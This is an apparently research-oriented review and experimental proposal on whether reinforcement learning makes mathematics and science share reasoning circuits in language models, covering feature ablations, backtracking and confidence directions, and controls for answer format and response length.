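Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 13 points, but lenient accuracy by only 3. The improvement that carried over from the easier problems to the harder ones was mostly in answer formatting. Both datasets are mathematics, so this doesn't show how much would carry over to science.

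Worked examples in the prompt can also supply a format without any training. In one comparison, examples raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the RL model reached without them. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the RL model reached 61.4%. A model can pick up a method as well as a format from examples, so the GSM8K result doesn't isolate the effect of format. The MATH-500 result suggests that reinforcement learning provided something that a few examples can't.

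### Switching the arithmetic features off

Du and colleagues found a set of features, which they call R, that affect whether the trained model's answers are right when they are removed. This suggests that reinforcement learning changed more than layout. To qualify, a feature had to be active on correct solutions that the base model rarely produced, respond differently to hard and trivial mathematics prompts, strengthen on four mathematics tests, and be prominent late in responses.

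They removed R's contribution from the RL model wherever its features were active and graded the answers leniently. Accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of seven formatting features, F, changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points, or one problem in 120. Removing random sets of the same size as R had almost no effect.

This is the most direct separation of formatting from reasoning so far, because each comparison covers a weakness in the others. Removing R might have lowered accuracy by damaging the model in general, but the random sets make that unlikely. Removing F might have had no effect because the intervention was too weak, but the same intervention on R did have an effect. All the tests used the same trained model, so differences in teacher, base model or training data can't explain the result. Lenient grading also keeps a missing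 wrapper from counting as a wrong answer.

Individual responses are consistent with this. Without R, the model still wrote steps that looked orderly but used wrong numbers in them. Removing F changed the surface form, but the answer stayed correct.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, removing R lowers GSM8K accuracy by 30 to 37 points. A model that scores 35.8% can't lose 37 points, so these figures must come from a different evaluation with a higher starting score. R had a similar effect in models trained with GRPO, REINFORCE and two other setups, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

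R was also active on logical-deduction problems from BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but removing it left accuracy essentially unchanged on those problems and on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. A researcher who compared only active features would conclude that arithmetic and logic share R, although only arithmetic depended on it. Du and colleagues conclude that R supports arithmetic and is not a universal reasoning circuit, but if the small model was already close to guessing on the other tests, its accuracy had little room to fall.

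Switching R on in the base model had much less effect than switching it off in the trained one. Adding R's directions uniformly didn't reproduce the gain of about 34 points from reinforcement learning, and holding its features at a fixed activation gained at most 6. R stays active as the response goes on in the trained model but fades in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that R reflects a computation the model has to sustain, which a constant intervention can't replace. A simpler possibility is that earlier layers do the arithmetic and R carries the result, in which case activating R in layer 27 comes too late to start the calculation.

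### What the double comparison leaves open

The features that Du and colleagues switched on appear to differ from the formatting features they switched off. None of the features they list as strengthened by training is in F. Removing the strengthened features from the RL model would test whether its accuracy depends on them. This test matters most for the operator feature. A full double comparison would also report wrapper use after each removal. Ideally, removing formatting features would lower wrapper use but not lenient accuracy, and removing R would do the reverse.

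R includes only features that were prominent late in responses, so some may help to write the final number rather than calculate it. The wrong numbers in earlier steps are evidence against this, but they come from individual examples. Removing R only before the model first states its answer would be a better test.

Du and colleagues got clear results from removing features only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their results at 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive, so the separation may not hold in larger models. They also identified R using only mathematics. To test whether mathematics and science share reasoning features, a researcher would need to select features in each domain and remove each set in both domains.

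The study covers response length only briefly, but one run shows that length can be misleading. The model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learnt to give only a tagged answer, while its responses to GSM8K and MATH-500 stayed at their normal length.

### Removing the signal behind "wait"

Longer responses from reasoning models often include checks that begin with "wait" or "actually". *Backtracking is Decorative*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested whether correct answers depend on these checks. It found that an internal signal leads the model to backtrack and is present before the model writes the word. Removing this signal roughly halved backtracking without changing accuracy, in several model families and on both math and non-math problems.

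A circuit can therefore control what the model writes in several domains without measurably contributing to correct answers. Whether it counts as necessary depends on the outcome the researcher chooses, since it is necessary for much of the backtracking but not, on this evidence, for accuracy.

In one model, the study traced the whole backtracking circuit and found four parts. A sensor and a part that evaluates whether the solution is on track both feed into a gate, which controls a final part that produces the backtracking word. The base model already had every part except the gate. How the gate combines its inputs depends on the domain, and a preregistered framework correctly predicted the sign of the combination in every domain tested.

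Suppose the same signal encourages backtracking in mathematics but discourages it in another subject. A circuit study that ranks components by absolute score would count the components carrying that signal as fully shared, even though they have opposite effects in the two subjects.

Accuracy may be preserved because most backtracking doesn't change the answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer but proposed it about five to nine times on average. In those responses, stopping after the first proposal would have given the same result, though checks made before it could still affect the answer.

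Halving backtracking also leaves the other half, which may include the most useful checks. A small loss in accuracy would also be hard to detect. Suppose the model solves 4% of problems only because it backtracks. Removing half of the backtracking at random would lower accuracy by 2 points, but the standard error of an 80% score on 500 problems is already 1.8 points. Finding no change in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence when the test has more problems.

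### One direction for confidence, backtracking and length

Cheng and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations can control backtracking. To find it, they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it proposed an answer, then subtracted the average activation at low ratings from the average at high ratings. In each model, the directions from the five sets of questions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, so mathematics and science questions gave nearly the same direction.

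Pushing the models towards high confidence made them backtrack less and stop sooner. In Olmo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model, applying a direction found on AIME problems from the start shortened responses by 9% on AIME and by 14% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. A component that carries this signal could easily appear in both the mathematics and science circuits and affect response length without doing any of the mathematics or science.

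Steering usually had a small effect on accuracy, but not always a negligible one. Steering from the start lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points in Olmo, 0.4 in Qwen3 32B and 1.2 in a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Olmo's AIME score fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct responses out of 120. When Cheng and colleagues waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo's score recovered to 79.2%. They suggest that too much confidence early on prevents useful revisions. The model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit this explanation, because its AIME score was lower with the delay (58.3%) than without it (60.8%), though differences this small may be noise.

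In another experiment, they started steering at answers proposed partway through a response, which shortened the rest by an average of 1,323 tokens with little loss of accuracy. But they compared only steering doses that kept accuracy close to its original level, so the result shows that such doses exist, not that shortening responses is generally harmless.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) derived a similar direction from a task without mathematics. They wrote conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, and compared the model's activations before and after it satisfied the rule. Steering Qwen3-8B along this direction reduced backtracking on AIME problems and also made the model's code shorter, with fewer comments.

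Training unrelated to reasoning can change where a model falls on this axis. When Jiang and colleagues used DPO to make models prefer an arbitrary word such as "grapefruit", the word moved up the axis. Asking the models to use that word in variable names then made them write shorter code with fewer comments. A reward for one habit can therefore affect style in an unrelated task through a shared signal.

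These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Backtracking is Decorative* that steering along a few directions can't recover the gate. One explanation is that such steering changes the gate's inputs instead of the gate itself. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives this some support. It found a direction in a base model's activations that reliably triggers backtracking in the reasoning model made from it, without directly raising the probability of words such as "wait".

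### When backtracking does help

Other studies have found that backtracking corrects errors. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps also led to the correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. These figures don't directly contradict the removal experiment, because they cover only checks that led to an explicit correction, and many backtracks just confirm an answer.

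*The Shape of Overthinking* examined 6,000 AIME solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that correct solutions often had single, early repairs, while wrong solutions more often had serious backtracks that clustered late. Hard problems could cause both the late backtracking and the wrong answer, so the pattern doesn't show that late backtracking does harm. Still, if some backtracks help and others hurt, an intervention that removes both kinds could leave average accuracy unchanged.

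The benefit of backtracking also depends on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), models that learnt to backtrack in text didn't always do better than models that tried several solutions in parallel. The better approach depended on the puzzle (CountDown or Sudoku), the size of the model and the training method. Reinforcement learning worked particularly well with backtracking and let models discover efficient new strategies. A finding that backtracking is unnecessary on one set of problems may therefore not hold for problems that require more search.

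Models can also backtrack without using stock phrases. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in hidden steps instead of text, and counted a backtrack when the model's leading answer changed and stayed changed. The models backtracked on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those than on the rest. This comparison is correlational, and the models may revise more on questions they can solve. Still, in 72% of revisions the models abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so these revisions look more like correction than habit.

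Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count revisions. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases from a fixed list, including "actually", "instead" and "rather than", and cautions that this is a surface measure, not a count of real revisions. An intervention could halve the phrase count by changing the model's wording, even if the model revises its work as often as before. Also counting how often the model changes its answer would detect this.

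### Finding components by accuracy and by length

Most attribution scores in earlier comparisons measured how components affect the probability of a text. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores components by their effect on an outcome of the whole response. The outcome can be whether the answer is right or how many tokens the response contains, so researchers can use the same method to search for accuracy neurons and length neurons.

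Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), scores responses as GRPO does, with an advantage that is positive for outcomes above the group's average and negative for those below it. IPG then calculates how each neuron's activation affects the probability of the tokens, multiplied by the advantage, without changing the weights. Like EAP-IG, it averages the gradient along a path, here from zero to the neuron's actual activation. It then sums the results over the whole response.

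Weighting each neuron's contributions by the responses' advantages should remove some of the formatting from the scores. Suppose two right responses have advantages of +1, two wrong ones have advantages of −1, and all four open with the same tag. A neuron that contributes 0.3 to the tag each time scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A neuron that contributes 0.3 to the calculation in each right response and 0.1 in each wrong one scores 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. The cancellation fails if right answers use the tag more often, or if the grader rewards the tag. It would work best with a grader that is lenient about formatting and a model that already uses the format consistently.

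Removing the features that IPG selected in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features lowered it to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following, removing the selected features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, a slightly smaller drop than with random features. The selected features therefore matter much more for mathematics than for general instruction following. But the study did not compare them with formatting features like Du and colleagues' set F. One of the study's example features is most active on "the answer" in "Therefore, the answer is 14", which could be part of a conclusion or just a way of announcing one.

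Strengthening neurons chosen on MATH-500 also improved the model's code. It solved 21.3% of the 164 HumanEval programming problems, up from 11.6%, or about 16 more problems. This is some evidence for a component shared between domains. But the mathematics model may have started at 11.6% partly because it didn't present its code properly, so the gain could include format. Strengthening neurons chosen on code raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 21.1% to 22.7%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

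In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strengthening the IPG neurons raised GPQA accuracy from 23.2% to 27.3%, but strengthening random neurons raised it to 27.8%. The gain from the IPG neurons is therefore not, on its own, evidence of transfer from mathematics to science.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used IPG, with length as the outcome, to select neurons in a 1.5B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Scaling these neurons' activations changed the length of GSM8K solutions without reducing accuracy. They take this as a sign that separate components control length and reasoning ability. The evidence is incomplete, because the matching experiment on accuracy used a different model. A stronger test would select length neurons and accuracy neurons in the same model, compare their overlap with chance, and measure both length and accuracy after changing each set. If mathematics and science share reasoning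 circuits, their accuracy neurons should still overlap after the length neurons are excluded.

### When the intervention finds the answer instead of the reasoning

Researchers can also corrupt one part of a written solution, instead of changing the activations, and measure how far accuracy falls. Garcia removed the answer line and showed that such tests can lead researchers to mistake the position of the answer for the position of the reasoning.

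Garcia tested this further with solutions whose steps were all correct but whose last line stated a wrong answer. A model that relied on the steps would ignore that line, but 7-billion-parameter models from several families gave almost no correct answers. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so only about 1% of the time.

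The part of a solution that seems important can also depend on where the needed information appears. Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions set out the key quantities at the start and never restated the answer at the end. Corrupting the start of these solutions lowered accuracy by 77 points, whereas the end seemed important in the same kind of test on another set of solutions.

However, Garcia found that models had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases, so they probably used the intermediate steps as they wrote them. The problem is therefore less of a concern when features are removed during writing, as in Du and colleagues' experiments, than when circuits are computed from finished text.

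Garcia recommends three checks before interpreting a corruption test. The first is to ask the model the question without any solution, because a model that can still answer it doesn't need the steps. The second is to record where the solutions state the answer, and the third is to corrupt every position, not just the end. In a comparison of mathematics and science, the second check matters most if training has given solutions in both domains the same closing line. Corrupting the end would then cause a similar loss in both, even if the reasoning before it had nothing in common.

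## A combined experiment and how to read its results

No published study seems to have compared circuits in two domains while controlling for both answer format and response length. The experiment below is therefore a proposal that combines methods from separate studies. Du and colleagues came closest when they removed arithmetic and formatting features separately, but they trained only on mathematics and didn't control for length. Xin and colleagues compared rewards for correctness, format and length but didn't examine the models' internals.

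### The arms

Suppose the two domains are mathematics and science. Every run starts from the same base model, and all but the science run use the same mathematics problems in the same order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trained models to reason in Greek, set up its runs comparing different rewards this way and also kept the hardware and seed the same, so that only the reward differed.

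| Arm | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Correctness reward on mathematics | The overlap was already there before training |
| Correctness reward on science | The rise is peculiar to training on mathematics |
| Format-only reward | Learning the layout is enough |
| Length-only reward | A change in length is enough |
| SFT on the mathematics model's correct responses | The rise requires a reward |
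| SFT on the same responses with corrupted reasoning | Layout, length and wording are enough together |
| Untrained base model with the template in its prompt | Seeing the layout is enough, without training |

The **format-only reward** needs a strict rule. In *Ring-Zero*, a rule that checked only the thinking tags let the model ramble after its answer. Also requiring closed answer tags, with the response ending right after them, prevented this. Even with a strict rule, this arm isn't a pure format control. Lyu cites an experiment in which rewarding any boxed expression raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 accuracy by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. If some of that gain comes from better reasoning, this arm will make format look more important than it is.

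The **length-only reward** should track the response lengths in the correctness run. Both runs train on the same problem at the same step, so the target can be the average length of the correctness run's responses to that problem. If that average is 400 tokens, the length run could give a reward of 1 to any response of 300 to 500 tokens and 0 otherwise. A reward that rose smoothly towards the target would work poorly with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all eight responses are close to the target, being five tokens closer could count as much as being right instead of wrong does in the correctness run. The band also can't be too narrow, or few responses would fall inside it early in training. Nohara and colleagues found that in the first steps of training, the lengths of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to a single problem had a standard deviation 1.1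 times their average.

Simpler length rewards can make responses too long. When Xin and colleagues used a reward that grew in proportion to length, 52.9% of responses hit the token limit by step 54. In their runs with the correctness reward, responses got shorter, so a length-only arm might have to train the model to write shorter responses. The researcher should also check the length of the science responses, since *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that length changes differently in each domain.

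A length reward may also change more than length. Xin and colleagues found that adding a length reward to the format reward made the model use words such as "verify" and "alternatively" more often, especially on hard problems. Training on mathematics with this combined reward raised the score on CruxEval, which asks a model to predict a program's output, from 27.5% to 57.6%, while training with the correctness reward lowered it to 20.9%. Part of this difference may come from how the models presented their answers, but the results show that a control arm can have large effects outside the training domain.

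The **SFT arms** should use the RL model's own responses rather than reference solutions, because training on reference solutions can reduce the control's accuracy, a change unrelated to format. In the same study, SFT on reference solutions lowered MATH500 accuracy from 61.7% to 51.3%, while repeated SFT on the model's own well-formatted responses raised it to 71.3%.

To **corrupt the reasoning**, the researcher can shuffle the steps in each response while keeping its opening, tags and closing answer in place. The two SFT arms then have the same tokens, length and layout, and differ only in the order of the steps. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this is about the right amount of corruption, because training on shuffled steps left their model's accuracy almost unchanged. Keeping the opening in place should prevent the misplaced "wait" that began most of that model's responses.

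Shuffled solutions are still less like the model's own writing than the original solutions are, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT changes far more weights when the text is unfamiliar to the model. The researcher should therefore check how many weights each SFT arm changed and whether the shuffled arm's lenient accuracy stayed near the base model's.

The **prompted base model** takes very little compute to test and may reproduce a surprising amount of the change. Du and colleagues added worked examples to the base model's prompt and compared the resulting feature changes with those from reinforcement learning. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.46, and the two sets of features that weakened most had a Jaccard index of 0.70.

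### Measuring the circuits

Every model should process the same finished solutions, drawn in equal numbers from the base model and the two correctness runs, in both domains. The base model rarely solves some of the problems, but sampling it repeatedly can produce a correct solution. Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once.

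The researcher then marks the content tokens and computes scores from those alone, once with step breaks included and once without. The researcher should also leave out the sentence that states the final answer, because Garcia found that it can dominate corruption tests on both arithmetic and commonsense questions.

All circuits should have the same number of components. Some researchers instead keep as many components as a circuit needs to reproduce the model's behaviour, but training can change that number. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits selected after ordinary SFT were about half the size of those in the unmodified model, and smaller in 24 of 32 task-model combinations. Smaller circuits overlap less by chance, so an SFT control could appear to share less for this reason alone.

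The researcher should repeat the comparison at several circuit sizes and with circuits defined by heads and blocks, by neurons, and by features. Because circuits for unrelated tasks also have much in common, the researcher should report each overlap index alongside the value expected by chance and the overlap with an unrelated task.

Using several tests in each domain also helps. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the average overlap between tasks in the same domain with the average across domains, then shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. If reinforcement learning makes mathematics and science share more reasoning circuits, this gap should shrink for those two domains while their overlap with unrelated tasks stays flat. If overlap rises between all pairs of tasks, the change isn't specific to mathematics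 and science.

Some of the noise is avoidable. Wu and colleagues developed CEAP, an alternative to EAP-IG. Its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's and were at least as stable when the researchers resampled the data. Méloux and colleagues point out that the usual index weights all connections equally, and that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core. Correlating all the mathematics scores with all the science scores is a simple alternative that needs no cut-off.

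### Removing mathematics components and testing science

The researcher removes the components that matter for mathematics and measures lenient accuracy in science, because overlap can't show whether science answers depend on those components.

Removing the whole mathematics circuit would be uninformative. When Li and Subramani divided pairs of circuits into common and task-specific parts, removing the common part did the most damage on every task except addition, whether or not the paired tasks were related. It would be better to remove the components that matter more for mathematics than for ordinary text. *CircuitLens* (2026) selects attention heads by this kind of contrast, although it doesn't claim to have verified a causal pathway.

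The damage from the mathematics set needs to be compared with the damage from two other kinds of set. The first is a random set of the same size and with the same mix of component types. With 19 random sets, the mathematics set has a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage by luck. The second is a format set, made of the components that score highest on format tokens and the heads that attend most to those tokens.

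*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) shows that such heads can be few and important. It studied models that answer without thinking when their prompt contains an empty pair of thinking tags. About 90% of heads gave those tags less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model gave them 10% or more. The change from reinforcement learning passed through the heads that attended to the tags. Heads like these could easily appear in the circuits for both mathematics and science.

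The effect of removing components on science performance means little unless removing the same components clearly harms mathematics performance. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues tested, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME24 score. Removing heads from the base model's circuit raised it as much, and removing heads from a trivia circuit raised it nearly as much. These results can't show which heads the model uses for mathematics, so they can't show whether it also uses those heads for science.

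The science test also needs room for scores to fall. GPQA would be a bad choice for a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 24.2% before training and 25.8% after training with the correctness reward in the runs by Xin and colleagues. The difference is three questions, and both scores are close to guessing. Science problems with short numerical answers would be better, and would also exclude components that only help the model choose a lettered option.

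The researcher can express the result as a ratio:

transfer = (science loss from the mathematics set − science loss from random sets) / (mathematics loss from the mathematics set − mathematics loss from random sets)

Suppose removing the mathematics set lowers accuracy by 30 points in mathematics and 12 in science, while removing random sets lowers it by 4 and 3 points on average. Subtracting the random-set drops gives a transfer of 9/26, or 0.35. But if removing the format set lowers science accuracy by 11 points, nearly as much as removing the mathematics set does, the 0.35 is weak evidence of shared reasoning.

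The researcher should set the thresholds for high and low values before seeing the results, because it's easy to call 0.35 either one afterward. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) set its thresholds in advance for many of its experiments. It counted transfer as substantial from 0.6, partial from 0.3 to 0.6, and null below 0.3 or when the confidence interval included zero. It measured transfer differently, so the exact values may not suit this experiment.

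Even high transfer shows only that both domains need the components. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) studied attention heads that were necessary for a task. Their activations contained the relevant information, and restoring the heads repaired the damage, but moving their activations from one prompt to another did not cleanly transfer the computation. To claim that mathematics and science use the same computation, a researcher would need a similar test between the two domains. It should include a control in which the two prompts have the same answer, because patching can carry over much of the model's state instead of one specific step.

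### Subtracting the control's overlap

Suppose that circuits have 100 components each, and that the mathematics and science circuits have 72 in common in the base model. After the correctness reward they have 81 in common, and after the format-only reward 79. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model | Components in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 72 | 0.56 |
| Format-only reward | 79 | 0.65 |
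| Correctness reward | 81 | 0.68 |

The index rises by 0.12 under the correctness reward and by 0.09 under the format-only reward. The increase beyond the format-only control is 0.03, which corresponds to two components out of 100.

A difference of 0.03 could be due to chance, depending on how much the index varies between runs. Suppose four correctness runs give 0.66, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.70, and four format-only runs give 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68. The averages are still 0.68 and 0.65, but the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.01 to 0.07. With this much variation, the experiment would need about ten runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03.

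The wording of the problems could also produce a difference of this size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, keeping the top 5% of connections. The average index was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what differed between versions. When there were at least three versions, the least similar pair was typically 0.07 below the average.

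More runs would narrow the interval, but the subtraction would still be only approximate, because the index can't exceed 1 and isn't proportional to the number of common components. Going from 72 to 73 common components adds 0.012, while going from 95 to 96 adds 0.018, so equal differences in the index don't represent equal amounts of sharing at different levels of overlap.

Format and reasoning may also interact. Each circuit has only 100 places, so a layout component can push out a reasoning component, and some components may serve both purposes. Suppose the researcher adds a run that rewards correct answers in any layout, and this model's layout stays as it was in the base model. If its circuits have 77 components in common, the index is 0.63. Better reasoning then adds five common components when the layout stays the same, but only two when the model has also learnt the new layout. The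 interaction is

0.68 − 0.65 − 0.63 + 0.56 = −0.04

Subtracting the format control gives an effect of 0.03 for reasoning, while the run with an unchanged layout gives 0.07. If the effects of reasoning and format simply added up, these two estimates would be equal. Neither is the single correct value, so the researcher should report both.

The control may also be a poor match. If the format-only model uses the template in 70% of its responses and the correctness model in 95%, the subtraction leaves some of the formatting change in the result. If the format-only reward also improved the model's reasoning, the subtraction removes part of the reasoning change too.

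### What each pattern of results would mean

The controls in the table are the format-only, length-only and shuffled-solution arms. A loss in science counts only if it exceeds the losses from both the random sets and the format set.

| Overlap after correctness reward | Overlap in the controls | Loss in science | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises as much | No | Format or length can explain the rise, and there is no evidence of shared reasoning |
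| Rises | Rises less | Yes | Both domains need common components, and training increased the overlap by more than the controls did |
| Rises | Rises less | No | The scores pick out more of the same components, but science doesn't measurably need them |
| Rises | Rises as much | Yes | Both domains need common components, but the rise is no evidence that rewarding correct answers created the sharing |
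| Stays the same | Stays the same | Yes | Both domains need common components, and the index can't show whether training changed this |

When overlap stays the same but removing the shared components still lowers science scores, the next step is to remove the same components from the base model. If science scores drop about 9 points more than they do with the control sets, both before and after training, the sharing was probably there from the start. If that difference grows from 2 points to 9, science has come to depend more on components that were already in both circuits, which the Jaccard index can't detect.

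If performance on science questions doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret. Other components may take over when the researcher removes the target set, or the test may have too few questions to show a small drop. Removing larger sets can help, as long as the model still works when random sets of the same size are removed.

The most favourable pattern would be more convincing if removing components found in the science-trained model also lowered accuracy in mathematics. Comparing the RL model with the SFT arm trained on correct responses can then show whether the reward mattered. If overlap rises as much in that arm as in the RL model, but not in the shuffled arm, training on well-ordered solutions is enough to produce the increase, which could still reflect shared reasoning.

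### Cost and a smaller version

Four of the seven arms need reinforcement learning, so four runs of each makes 16 training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports about 78 GPU-hours per reward arm. Nohara and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, needed at least 576 GPU-hours for the slowest run in each setting. At these rates, the 16 runs would take about 1,250 to 9,200 GPU-hours. Some runs may also fail. One of Nohara and colleagues' length-penalty runs broke down but succeeded when they restarted it with the same settings.

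Testing the removals takes much more compute than finding the circuits. One mathematics set, one format set and 19 random sets, each tested on 500 problems per domain, require 21,000 responses from every model. The researcher can avoid most of this work by testing removals only in the base model, the mathematics-trained models and the format-only models.

With only three trained arms, the best choice is probably the correctness reward on mathematics, the format-only reward, and SFT on shuffled solutions. The base model needs no training, so it can still serve as a baseline with and without the template. The format-only arm uses the same training method as the correctness arm. The shuffled arm controls for layout, length and wording together, and takes fewer resources than training with a length-only reward, which may never produce the target lengths. If overlap rises clearly more in the correctness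 arm than in both of the others, neither the layout nor a shared style of long response is likely to explain the difference. But the researcher couldn't tell whether the reward was necessary, or whether training on science would have the same effect.

It makes sense to train the correctness arm first and measure how its responses change, because the result can affect which control arm to run. If the model already used the template consistently and only its responses got longer, as might happen with a base model like Lyu's 32-billion-parameter one, a length-only arm would be more useful than a format-only one. If the budget doesn't cover four runs of each arm, it is better to cut arms than runs per arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found a difference of 7.7 percentage points in a control that varied only the seed, and a single run per arm can't distinguish a difference like that from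 an effect of the reward.
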